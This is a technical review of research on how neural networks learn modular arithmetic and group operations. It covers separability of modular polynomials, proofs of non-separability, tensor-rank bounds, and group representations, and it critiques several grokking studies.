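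But the group can't be arbitrarily large. Let $g_1(n_1)=n_1$ and $g_2(n_2)=p\,n_2$, and add modulo p². For p = 5, the pair (3, 4) gives 3 + 20 = 23, and no other pair has this sum. Since every pair has its own sum, h can assign any answer to any pair, which makes every table separable, even a table of random numbers.

A small group is useful because its sums repeat. With sums modulo 97, each sum belongs to 97 pairs, and training on half of the table includes about 48 of them. With sums modulo 9,409, each sum belongs to one pair, so the training data contains no information about the sums of unseen pairs. Nobody has measured how large the group can be before training fails. The partly random tables by Gu and colleagues suggest that repetition matters. Networks could handle a random part whose entries each occurred 64 times in the full table, but not one whose entries occurred four times.

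The form of the inputs also matters. Kam and colleagues' network, which received numbers as fixed points on a circle, failed on a² + b² even though it is separable. The hypotheses therefore require one-hot inputs or another table with a free entry for each number.

### A separable polynomial that can't be learned from half of the pairs

Even with one-hot inputs and sums modulo p, the first hypothesis is false as worded. Consider

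$$(n_1+n_2)^{96}\bmod 97$$

The polynomial (n₁ + n₂)⁹⁶ mod 97 is separable, with the 96th power as h. By Fermat's little theorem, the answer is 0 if n₁ + n₂ is 0 or 97 and 1 for all other pairs, so each row and column of the answer table contains exactly one 0.

In a two-layer network with separate input tables, only the training pairs connect the number 3 in the first table to the number 94 in the second. If the pair (3, 94) is missing from the training data, the training examples in row 3 are all ones. When the network trains on half of all pairs, about 48 of the 97 zeros are missing. There are a huge number of ways to place them in the remaining rows and columns, and all fit the training data equally well. No training method can therefore reliably find the missing zeros, although a network that always answers 1 is right about 99% of the time.

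The hypothesis therefore needs the condition that h gives answers that differ enough to show how the rows and columns are arranged. The fourth power modulo 97 takes 25 different values, and networks learned (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ after training on half of the pairs. The 48th power takes only the values 0, 1 and 96, so (n₁ + n₂)⁴⁸ would be a good borderline case to test.

The hypotheses don't specify a training fraction either, and this matters for ordinary polynomials too. The transformer that Furuta and colleagues trained on half of the pairs reached only 91% on the separable polynomial (a − b)⁴.

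### Proving that a polynomial is not separable

A polynomial can be separable even if it contains a product of the operands. For example, a² + 2ab + b² equals (a + b)². To show that a polynomial isn't separable, we have to rule out every possible choice of $g_1$, $g_2$ and h. For a² + ab + b² modulo 97, we can do this by counting how often each answer occurs.

Suppose that this polynomial equals $h(g_1(a)+g_2(b))$, with the sum taken modulo 97. If $g_1$ had the same value for two different numbers a and a′, their rows in the answer table would be identical. But the answers in the two rows differ by

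$$(a-a')(a+a'+b)$$

which is 0 only for b = −a − a′. The rows agree in just one column, so $g_1$ must take 97 different values, that is, each number from 0 to 96 once.

Within a column, b is fixed, so the sum $g_1(a)+g_2(b)$ also takes each value once. Every column therefore contains the answers h(0), h(1), …, h(96) in some order. An answer that occurs r times in one column occurs r times in every column and 97r times in the table.

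The polynomial breaks this rule. In the column for b = 0, the answer is a², which is 0 only for a = 0. In the column for b = 1, the answer is a² + a + 1, which is 0 for both a = 35 (35² + 35 + 1 = 1,261 = 13 × 97) and a = 61. The answer 0 occurs once in the first column and twice in each of the other 96, which makes 193 times, and 193 is not a multiple of 97.

Sums modulo 96 work for multiplication but not for this polynomial. If we leave out the pairs that contain a 0, the rows still differ, and by the same reasoning every answer would have to occur a multiple of 96 times. To count the answers, let x = a − 35b and y = a − 61b. Each pair (a, b) corresponds to exactly one pair (x, y), and the polynomial becomes xy. The equation xy = v has 96 solutions for every nonzero v. If v is a square, two of these solutions have a = 0 and two have b = 0, which leaves 92, and 92 is not a multiple of 96.

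| Answer | Occurrences among all pairs | Occurrences among nonzero operands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193 | 192 |
| Each of the 48 nonzero squares | 96 | 92 |
| Each of the 48 non-squares | 96 | 96 |
| Separability requires a multiple of | 97 | 96 |

The polynomial a² + ab + b² is therefore outside the class for both sums. For sums modulo p, this result holds for every prime except 3, where the polynomial equals (a − b)². The proof doesn't cover larger groups, and with a group of 9,409 elements every table is separable.

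The same method works for other polynomials, such as a³ + ab. Its rows also all differ, and 0 again occurs 193 times, 97 of them in the row for a = 0 and one in each other row, at b = −a². Among nonzero operands, the answer 1 occurs only 93 times, so sums modulo 96 fail as well.

For a³ + ab² + b, the polynomial that networks failed to learn in three separate studies, the column for b = 0 contains only cubes. The column for b = 1 contains 3, at a = 1, which is not a cube modulo 97, so the two columns don't contain the same answers. Columns also differ when both operands are nonzero. The column for b = 1 contains the values of a³ + a + 1, and the column for b = −1 contains the same values reduced by 2. If these two columns contained each answer the same number of times, all 97 answers would have to be equally frequent, which is impossible because each column has only 96 entries.

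*Grokking Modular Polynomials* presents its near-misses as non-separable without proving it. The proof is short for (2n₁ + 3n₂)⁴ − n₁². All of its columns differ, so if it were separable, every row would contain the same answers the same number of times. But the only answer that occurs exactly once is 0 in the row for n₁ = 0 and −1 in the row for n₁ = 1. Longer calculations show that the other two near-misses also aren't separable with sums modulo p when p is 97 or 23.

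### Separable or factorisable

Furuta and colleagues proposed a different criterion, factorizability. In their experiments, transformers easily learned polynomials that are "factorizable" into powers of a + b or a − b, even when these contained products of the operands. Sums of powers such as a² + b² were also easy. They suggest that the difference in difficulty between (a + b)² and a² + ab + b², which they call non-factorizable, shows the importance of factorization.

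In the usual sense of the word, however, their main example does factor modulo 97:

$$a^2+ab+b^2=(a-35b)(a-61b)$$

The list of difficult polynomials also includes a³ + ab, which factors as a(a² + b) for any modulus. Conversely, a² − b does not factor, but the transformer learned it from 40% of the pairs.

| Polynomial | Factors modulo 97 | Separable | Smallest training fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
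| (a + b)² | yes | yes | 30% |
| a² + b² | (a − 22b)(a + 22b) | yes | 30% |
| a² − b | no | yes | 40% |
| ab + b | (a + 1)b | yes, with sums modulo 96 | 50% |
| (a − b)⁴ | yes | yes | 70% |
| a² + ab + b² | (a − 35b)(a − 61b) | no | 80% |
| a³ + ab | a(a² + b) | no | 90% |
| a² + ab + b² + a | no | no | not learned |
| a³ + ab² + b | no | no | not learned |

Every separable polynomial in the table needed at most 70% of the pairs, and every non-separable one needed at least 80% or was not learned at all. Factorisation doesn't separate the easy polynomials from the hard ones in this way. The evidence is limited, though, because only four of the polynomials are non-separable and the gap between the two groups is a single step of 10 percentage points.

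Furuta and colleagues may have meant "factorizable" more narrowly, to cover only powers of a + b and a − b. All such powers are separable, and so are the sums of powers that they treat as a second case. Separability is a single rule that covers both cases, as well as (a + b)² + a + b, which is s² + s with s = a + b.

Changing the modulus can test separability and factorisation against each other. Modulo 97, a² + b² factors because 22² = −1. Modulo 59, −1 has no square root, so a² + b² doesn't factor, but it's still separable. If factorisation mattered, a² + b² should be harder to learn modulo 59 than modulo nearby primes such as 53 and 61, where it does factor.

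Separability alone doesn't explain why ab + b needs more data than ab. In a two-layer network with separate input tables, ab + b = (a + 1)b is multiplication with relabelled rows, so it is as hard to learn as ab. But the transformer's shared table must store the logarithms of both n and n + 1 for each number n. For ab, one logarithm is enough, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the same function. The transformer learned every separable polynomial with $g_1=g_2$ from 30% of the pairs, including a³ + b³ and (a + b)⁷. For transformers, the hypothesis should therefore distinguish separable polynomials with $g_1=g_2$ from those with two different functions.

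Furuta and colleagues also looked for evidence in the networks' weights. During training on ab + b, the number of strong frequencies fell, as it does for addition, and the balance between cosines and sines also fell, as it does for multiplication. They concluded that the network combined features of both operations. But ab + b equals (a + 1)b, so a network can multiply a + 1 by b directly, without a separate addition.

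For a² + ab + b², the input table never developed a few strong frequencies, and the scores had no clear pattern. This analysis appears to come from networks trained on 30% of the pairs, which hadn't learned the polynomial. The lack of a pattern may therefore result from the failed training rather than from the polynomial itself. The weights of a network trained on at least 80% of the pairs would be more informative.

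### Non-separable functions that networks learn

The hypothesis that networks can learn only separable polynomials is wrong unless it specifies a training fraction. With enough data, Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned the non-separable polynomials a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. Gromov's two-layer network also reached perfect accuracy on a² + ab + b² when it trained on more than 95% of the input pairs.

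*Grokking Modular Polynomials* supports its second hypothesis with the results of Power and colleagues, stating that transformers and deeper networks have been unable to solve tasks outside the class. But Power and colleagues had already reported generalisation on x² + xy + y². They had also reported it for the operation that is x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even, and this isn't separable either. With sums modulo 97, the argument goes as follows:

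1. Every column contains all 97 answers, so different values of x always give different answers within a column. $g_1$ must therefore take all 97 values, and h must be invertible.
2. In the row for x = 0, the answer is 0 for every odd y. Since h is invertible, $g_2$ must have the same value for all odd y.
3. All the columns for odd y would then be identical. But the column for y = 1 contains x, and the column for y = 3 contains x/3.

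Each half of this operation is separable on its own. Subtraction can be written as a sum modulo 97, and division of nonzero numbers as a sum modulo 96. A network could learn both and use y to choose between them. As Power and colleagues point out, it would then have to treat x as an element of two different groups, depending on y.

They also trained on the product of two permutations of five objects, which networks learned from less than a third of the table. There are 120 such permutations, but sums modulo 120 can't reproduce their multiplication table. A classical theorem states that two groups whose tables match after relabelling have the same structure, and these two groups don't. The hypotheses cover only polynomials modulo a prime, but the networks' success with permutations suggests that the sum in the definition could be replaced by the operation of some other small group.

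Non-separable polynomials also differ among themselves, possibly because some follow a scaling rule. Multiplying a and b by any nonzero number t multiplies a² + ab + b² by t². Multiplying a by t and b by t² multiplies a³ + ab by t³. Modulo 97, each rule links the answer for a pair with nonzero a to the answers for 95 other pairs, which gives a network a lot of information about pairs it hasn't seen. Only four such scalings exist for a³ + ab² + b, including the trivial one that leaves a and b unchanged, and a² + ab + b² + a has only the trivial one.

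This matches which of the four polynomials the transformer learned modulo 97. But four polynomials are too few to establish a rule, and a³ + ab scales in the same way modulo 59 and 113, where the transformer didn't learn it.

The evidence fits Gromov's 2023 claim, which is one of degree, better than a strict line between learnable and non-learnable polynomials. Separable functions usually need less data, but non-separable functions may still be learnable with more.

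### Modular exponentiation

Powers with a variable exponent are a harder case for the hypothesis. Nguyen reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ modulo 41 with a transformer. As far as he knows, it is the first to learn this operation perfectly.

For nonzero a, the logarithm of aᵇ is b times the logarithm of a, so exponentiation modulo 41 is multiplication modulo 40 with relabelled rows and answers. For example, 6 is a primitive root modulo 41. To base 6, 36 = 6² has logarithm 2, so 36³ has logarithm 2 × 3 = 6, and 36³ ≡ 6⁶ ≡ 39 (mod 41).

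This table is not separable with sums modulo 40. The column for b = 1 contains every nonzero number once, so all the rows differ. If the table were separable, every column would therefore contain the same answers in some order. But the column for b = 40 contains only ones, by Fermat's little theorem.

Like the operation that switches between division and subtraction, exponentiation is separable in parts. When the logarithm of a and the exponent b are both invertible modulo 40, they multiply as elements of a commutative group. Only 16 of the 40 numbers are invertible, so these pairs make up 16% of the table. Every other pair includes a number that is not invertible. For example, 20 and 2 multiply to 0 modulo 40, which corresponds to (−1)² = 1 in terms of powers.

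Chen and colleagues showed that transformers can learn complete multiplication tables for composite moduli, but none of those moduli had a repeated prime factor. Nguyen's result may go further, because 40 = 2³ × 5 has the repeated factor 2. Training modulo 43 as well would show whether the repeated factor makes a difference, because 43 − 1 = 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 has none.

He doesn't give the details needed to judge how much his result counts against the hypothesis. If the transformer trained on 90% of the table, this would be another non-separable function learned with a lot of data. If it trained on 30%, this would be the strongest counterexample so far to the idea that non-separable functions need more data. The range of exponents also matters, because exponents that differ by 40 produce identical columns, and a network could copy answers between them. Some answers are also very common: in a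 table with 40 bases and 40 exponents, 180 of the 1,600 answers are 1, so a network that always outputs 1 is right 11% of the time.

*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* covers a wider range of numbers. Its four-layer transformer receives a base and an exponent of up to a million each and a modulus of up to 100. Each number is written in base 1000, so the base and exponent take at most two symbols each. Training uses 300,000 newly generated examples per epoch.

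Accuracy depended strongly on how the researchers chose the bases and exponents for training. When all values were equally likely, the transformer got 13% of the test examples right. When small values were more likely, so that about half of the bases and exponents were below 1,000, accuracy rose to 80%. Both figures are for a test set in which large numbers were common.

The transformer learned some moduli at the same time as their multiples. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92, which are all the multiples of 23 up to 100, rose from about 20% to 100%. Accuracy jumped similarly for multiples of 31, 39 and 47. The researchers take this as evidence that the transformer learned something about how these moduli are related. However, when they plotted the vectors for the numbers before and after the jump, they found no clear grouping of the multiples.

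Writing the numbers in base 999 worked about as well as base 1000, but the prime bases 1013 and 1279 were clearly worse. A likely reason is that in a composite base, the last symbol alone determines the remainder for some moduli, such as 8, 20, 25 and 50 in base 1000, or 27 and 37 in base 999. In a prime base above 100, the last symbol does not determine the remainder for any modulus in the experiment.

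These results don't test separability in the way that Nguyen's experiment could. For the modulus 97, the answer depends only on the base modulo 97 and, if the base isn't a multiple of 97, on the exponent modulo 96, which gives about 9,200 combinations. Over 3,000 epochs, the transformer receives roughly nine million examples for each modulus, so it almost certainly sees every combination many times. It has to find the remainders of large numbers it hasn't seen before, but it never has to predict the answer for a combination missing from its training data.

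The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that compute ordinary powers, where aᵇ is smaller than the modulus and needs no reduction. They found that the attention heads in the last layer were enough to match the accuracy of the full network. With moduli of at most 100, however, there are only 15 such cases in which both the base and the exponent are greater than 1, so the network could have memorised them.

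## Why a single group operation is easy to represent

Addition, multiplication and the other operations with cosine formulas have answer tables that split into a small number of simple products. To count these products, write the operation f as a cube-shaped array with p × p × p entries, where T(n, m, q) is 1 if f(n, m) = q and 0 otherwise. The rank of the array is the smallest number of products

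$$u(n)\,v(m)\,w(q)$$

that add up to it, where u, v and w are lists of p numbers, which may be complex. No published study appears to give these ranks for modular polynomials, but short calculations give exact values for the easy operations and limits for the hard ones.

### Operations with rank p

For addition, the array is

$$T(n,m,q)=\frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}e^{2\pi i kn/p}\;e^{2\pi i km/p}\;e^{-2\pi i kq/p}$$

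This sum has p products, so the rank is at most p. It can't be lower, because fixing m = 0 turns the array into the p × p identity matrix, and writing that matrix as a sum of products u(n)w(q) takes at least p of them.

A function h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)) that is separable modulo p also has rank at most p, because the substitutions and the summed readout from the cosine formula add no products.

Multiplication needs waves in the discrete logarithm. Let $\chi_k$ be the logarithmic wave with frequency k, with $\chi_k(0)=0$, and let δ(q) be 1 for q = 0 and 0 otherwise. Then

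$$T=\delta(q)+\chi_0(n)\chi_0(m)\Bigl[\tfrac{\chi_0(q)}{p-1}-\delta(q)\Bigr]+\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{k=1}^{p-2}\chi_k(n)\chi_k(m)\overline{\chi_k(q)}$$

The first term gives the answer 0 a score of 1 for every pair. Since $\chi_0$ is 1 for every nonzero number, the second term removes this score when neither operand is 0. Handling zero requires one additional product, for a total of p. Fixing m = 1 gives the identity matrix again, so the rank is exactly p.

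If a table contains all p answers and has rank p, then p products are enough to represent it. Their p readout lists must be linearly independent, so each value u(n)v(m) depends only on the answer f(n, m). Waves have this property for addition, and logarithmic waves have it for multiplication.

For n² + nm + m² modulo 97, if u and v are nonzero lists and u(n)v(m) is the same for all pairs with the same answer, both lists must be constant. The pairs (n, m), (m, n) and (n, −n − m) all have the same answer. Swapping the operands shows that v is a multiple of u, so u(m) = u(−n − m) whenever u(n) isn't 0. If u is nonzero at two different numbers, it must repeat after a shift by their difference, which makes it constant because 97 is prime. If u is nonzero at only one number, that number is 0, and u(n)u(m) is nonzero only for the pair (0, 0). This case is impossible because 192 other pairs also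 have the answer 0. Constant lists can't distinguish any answers, so the rank is greater than 97.

### The cost of a cross term

One way to find an upper bound for any polynomial is to use ordinary waves for the answer:

$$T(n,m,q)=\frac1p\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}e^{2\pi i t f(n,m)/p}\;e^{-2\pi i tq/p}$$

For each t, the factor containing f is a p × p matrix indexed by n and m. The rank of this matrix is the number of terms needed to write it as a sum of products of a function of n and a function of m. For f = n + m, only one product is needed per frequency.

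For nm, the matrix is $e^{2\pi i tnm/p}$. If t isn't 0, its rows are p different waves, so it has full rank. Together with the single product for t = 0, this makes

$$1+(p-1)\,p=p^2-p+1$$

products. Modulo 3, that is 7 products instead of 3. Modulo 97 it is 9,313 instead of 97, nearly as many as the table has pairs.

Terms that involve only one operand, such as n², don't change these ranks because they only multiply whole rows or columns of the matrix by nonzero numbers. The polynomials n² + nm + m² and n³ + nm therefore also require 9,313 products.

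With logarithmic waves, multiplication takes few products but addition takes many. By the Gauss-sum argument, such a wave contains every nonzero ordinary frequency, so the matrix $\chi_k(n+m)$ has rank p − 1 for every k except 0. Addition modulo 97 takes 9,218 products this way. A polynomial that both multiplies and adds the operands has no obvious basis in which both steps take few products.

The table compares the number of products with the smallest training fraction for Furuta and colleagues' transformer:

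| Operation modulo 97 | Products with ordinary waves for the answer | Products after relabelling | Training fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + m | 97 | 97 | 30% |
| nm | 9,313 | 97 | 30% |
| (n + m)² | 9,313 | 97 | 30% |
| n² + nm + m² | 9,313 | no reduction known | 80% |
| n³ + nm | 9,313 | no reduction known | 90% |
| n³ + nm² + m | 4,705 | no reduction known | not learned |

The square (n + m)² contains the cross term 2nm and has the same rank bound as nm when written in ordinary waves, but adding up the two roots in the readout lowers the bound to 97. A cross term therefore suggests a high rank but doesn't prove it. The large numbers are upper bounds, and the true ranks may be much lower, because the rank of a three-dimensional array is hard to calculate in general.

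These bounds also fail to rank the hard polynomials by how difficult they are to learn. The polynomial n³ + nm² + m needs only half as many products as n² + nm + m², because m and −m have the same square and the matrix for each nonzero t has rank 49 instead of 97. Yet networks have learned n² + nm + m² but not n³ + nm² + m.

Low rank should help a network generalise because it leaves fewer numbers to determine. At p = 97, half of the table specifies about 456,000 entries of the array. A sum of 97 products contains about 28,000 numbers, while a sum of 9,313 products contains 2.7 million. This comparison is only a rough guide, and low rank alone doesn't make an operation learnable. The function (n₁ + n₂)⁹⁶ has a rank of at most 97, but no method can reliably find its missing zeros from half of the pairs.

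### From products to hidden units

*Learning words in groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) uses rank to study two-layer networks. It starts with a network in which each hidden unit multiplies the weight for the first operand by the weight for the second. With N such units, the network can compute exactly those arrays of rank at most N over the real numbers.

They also show that a network with squaring needs at most twice as many units, because two squares can replace each real product, as in Li and colleagues' exact construction.

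Networks usually have real weights, which makes addition slightly more expensive. A frequency and its mirror frequency together require the cosine and sine of x + y, where x and y are the angles for the two operands. Three real products are enough:

$$A=\cos x\cos y,\quad B=\sin x\sin y,\quad C=(\cos x+\sin x)(\cos y+\sin y)$$

For angles a and b, let A = cos a cos b, B = sin a sin b and C = (cos a + sin a)(cos b + sin b). Then cos(a + b) = A − B and sin(a + b) = C − A − B. At p = 97, there are 48 pairs of nonzero frequencies. Each pair needs three products, and each product needs two squares, for a total of 144 products and 288 squares. The network doesn't need frequency 0, which adds the same amount to every score. This network has no noise and is smaller than Li and colleagues' network, which has 384 units.

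In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian reaches the same count by a different method. He proves that any commutative group with an odd number d of elements has exact solutions with 3(d − 1) squaring units, six for each pair of mirror frequencies. In an example with d = 7 and 20 hidden units, training produced exactly six units for each of the three pairs. About 95% of the solutions he found by gradient descent with weight decay matched his constructions. Those constructions also include a type with only four units per pair, so two squares for each product isn't always the minimum.

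Conversely, if a squaring network with N units gives exact scores of 1 and 0, the rank of the table is at most N + 2p. Each square $(u+v)^2$ expands into one mixed product and two terms that each depend on only one operand. The N units give N mixed products, and their one-operand terms together need at most 2p more. So an exact squaring network for a table with a very high rank must be very wide.

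But a network can answer correctly without exact scores. For addition modulo 97, a single pair of mirror frequencies gives the right answer the highest score, and this takes only three products, or six squaring units. The margin is then as small as with two sine units. Rank is the minimum number of products needed to reproduce the whole array, which can be much higher than the number needed to always choose the right answer.

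### Groups in which order matters

In a non-commutative group, ab and ba can differ, and waves can't represent this because ordinary numbers commute. Matrices can. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and an irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. For a finite group G with |G| elements, the array is

$$[ab=c]=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\rho}d_\rho\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr)$$

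The left side is 1 if ab = c and 0 otherwise. The sum includes every irreducible representation once, $d_\rho$ is the size of its matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For modular addition, every matrix is 1 × 1 and the formula reduces to the sum of waves.

Multiplying two matrices from a d × d representation takes d³ products by the ordinary method. The permutations of five objects have representations of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the rank of their multiplication table is at most the sum of the cubes of these sizes, which is 596. The table contains 14,400 pairs. This low rank is consistent with the result of Power and colleagues, whose transformer learned the table from less than a third of the pairs.

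In 1969, Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. Shutman and colleagues tested whether training finds such reductions. They restricted a product network to one representation at a time, trained it on all pairs, and repeated this 20 to 100 times for each width. As the width increased, runs with almost no error first appeared at about the number of units their formula gives, which is seven for a real 2 × 2 representation.

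In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reverse-engineered small networks trained on several groups. They concluded that the networks represent elements as matrices and multiply them, and they proposed such representations as the general mechanism. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on permutations and described a different mechanism based on cosets, which divide a group into blocks of equal size. For example, permutations of five objects can be divided by where they send the fifth object. McCracken and colleagues regard the coset result as refuting the claim that networks learn all groups through representations.

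The two accounts may be more similar than this suggests. If a hidden unit's weights depend only on where a permutation sends the fifth object, their Fourier transform contains only the constant part and one 4 × 4 representation. Such a unit would appear to specialise in a single representation even if it worked by sorting permutations into cosets, so a sparse spectrum alone isn't enough to distinguish the two mechanisms.

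McCracken and colleagues propose a common description for modular addition. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a ReLU unit with this wave is active on complete cosets. Modulo 67 there are no such cosets, because 67 is prime, but the unit is still active on numbers that are close together when counted in steps of the right size. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they conjecture that the description extends to other groups.

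*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for every finite group and with probability one over the random initial weights, each hidden unit keeps a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate, while all others fade. Each weight vector's matrix of Fourier coefficients for the surviving representation ends up with rank one. In a commutative group, the representation that is dominant at the start remains, and the others shrink exponentially.

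The coset weights for the fifth object also have rank-one coefficients, so this theorem doesn't rule out cosets. The theorem applies to networks with squaring, early in training, while the scores are still small. Its proof assumes training on every pair, so it doesn't cover generalisation.

### Words in groups

Shutman and colleagues then studied operations that use a group's multiplication several times. A word is a string of the letters a, b and their inverses, such as aba, and each word defines a function of two operands. In a commutative group, every word reduces to a power of a times a power of b. In non-commutative groups, the order of the letters can matter.

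The word a²b still reduces to plain multiplication, because the column for a can be a copy of the column for a². The word aba can be harder. In the group S₄ of permutations of four objects, it isn't multiplication with relabelled rows, columns and answers. If it were, each answer would appear equally often in every column. But aba is the identity only if b is the inverse of a², and the square of a permutation is never a swap of two objects. The identity therefore never appears in a column where b is a swap, but it appears ten times in the column where b is the identity.

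Shutman and colleagues calculated upper bounds for the ranks of such words and trained product networks on all pairs. D₈ is the group of the 16 symmetries of an octagon, and M₅(2) is a group with 32 elements:

| Word | Group | Pairs | Bound on the rank | Units in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a²b or aba | S₄ | 576 | 342 | 64 |
| a²b or aba | D₈ | 256 | 52 | 32 |
| a²b or aba | M₅(2) | 1,024 | 152 | 64 |
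| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | S₄ | 576 | 446 | 64 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | D₈ | 256 | 40 | 32 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | M₅(2) | 1,024 | 48 | 64 |

All these networks reached 100% accuracy with almost no error in their scores, often with far fewer units than the bound. For a²b in S₄, this is possible because the operation's table copies columns from the table for plain multiplication, so its rank can't be higher than that of plain multiplication, which is at most 64 even with ordinary matrix multiplication.

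A nearly perfect fit is better evidence of the border rank, the smallest number of products that can come arbitrarily close to the array, than of the exact rank. *A note on the gap between rank and border rank* (2015) studies the difference for algebras in which some power of a variable is 0. Multiplication modulo 4 behaves similarly because 2 × 2 = 0. Its exact rank is 5, but four products can approximate it as closely as desired if their weights can grow without limit.

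Ordinary two-layer networks also learned words from part of the table. Over 20 runs, a squaring network with 64 units, trained on 70% of the pairs for aba in S₄, had a median accuracy of 98% on the rest. For a²b in D₈, a ReLU network with 48 units trained on 80% of the pairs had a median accuracy of 92%, and its best run reached 100%. For the long word in M₅(2), a ReLU network with 64 units trained on half of the pairs had a median accuracy of 99.6%.

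M₅(2) is a weak test, however, because the group is nearly commutative. Swapping two elements either leaves their product unchanged or multiplies it by one fixed element, so the long word is almost the same as a³b⁴. The result for aba in S₄ is more informative because a network has to use a on both sides of b.

Shutman and colleagues don't explain why gradient descent finds low-rank solutions for general words. They call their account of the weights preliminary for ordinary networks with squaring or ReLU activations. They also cite *Grokking Modular Polynomials* as evidence that deeper networks can learn general polynomials, but that paper sets the weights by formula.

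### Two interacting operations

In all these successful cases, a network can combine its operands with a single group operation, even if it must use that operation more than once. A cross term added to other terms requires both addition and multiplication. This suggests, but does not prove, that networks can exploit one group operation but not two that interact.

The closest test comes from Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*. They trained networks to multiply pairs of numbers modulo 7 by rules that mix products and sums. One example is the rule for complex numbers:

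$$(a+bi)(c+di)=(ac-bd)+(ad+bc)\,i$$

The networks grokked this rule, but it is another example of a single group operation. The 48 nonzero elements are all powers of 2 + i, so each has a discrete logarithm modulo 48. With zero included, the table has rank 49, just as multiplication modulo a prime p has rank p.

Most of the possible rules don't have such a structure. A rule consists of eight coefficients modulo 7, so there are 5,764,801 rules, and almost 98% of them are neither commutative nor associative and have no identity element. Notsawo and colleagues sampled ten rules of each type that occurs and trained networks on 20% to 90% of the pairs. They report that the networks memorised the training pairs at small fractions and generalised after a delay at intermediate ones.

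This may not contradict the idea that networks can't combine two operations, because these rules have a property that polynomials such as n³ + nm² + m lack. Multiplying one operand by a number modulo 7 multiplies the answer by the same number. The 48 nonzero elements therefore fall into eight families of six multiples each, and the answer for one pair determines the answers for the 35 other pairs from the same two families. A network that learned this scaling rule would only have to memorise one answer for each of the 64 family combinations. When 30% of the pairs are in training, each combination appears about 11 times. Nobody has checked whether the networks work this way.

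Notsawo and colleagues also found that rules were easier to learn when their table of coefficients, which is much smaller than the array of answers, had a lower rank. At least part of this effect has a simple explanation. When they arrange the coefficients by output, a rank of 1 means that only seven of the 49 elements can occur as answers. When they arrange them by the first operand, a rank of 1 means that the rows of the answer table fall into seven groups of seven identical rows, which a network can copy.

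Their conclusion that associative rules without an identity element are easiest is less certain. The identity can be any of the 48 nonzero elements, and the square of one further element then determines the rule. Since this square has 49 possible values, there should be 48 × 49 = 2,352 rules with an identity, but they count only 996. The missing 1,356 seem to be among the 1,741 rules they count as commutative and associative without an identity, the type that was easiest for their networks.

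A formula can also contain both operations and still describe a single group. The maps x → ax + b modulo 7, with a ≠ 0, form a non-commutative group of 42 elements. Applying cx + d and then ax + b gives

$$acx+(ad+b)$$

This group has six 1 × 1 representations and one 6 × 6 representation, so its table of 1,764 pairs has a rank of at most 6 + 216 = 222. For n² + nm + m² modulo 43, whose table is almost the same size, the calculation with ordinary waves gives 1,807 products. If polynomials are hard because they mix addition and multiplication, both tables should be hard to learn. If they are hard because they lack a single group, networks should need much less data for the maps than for the polynomial. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.
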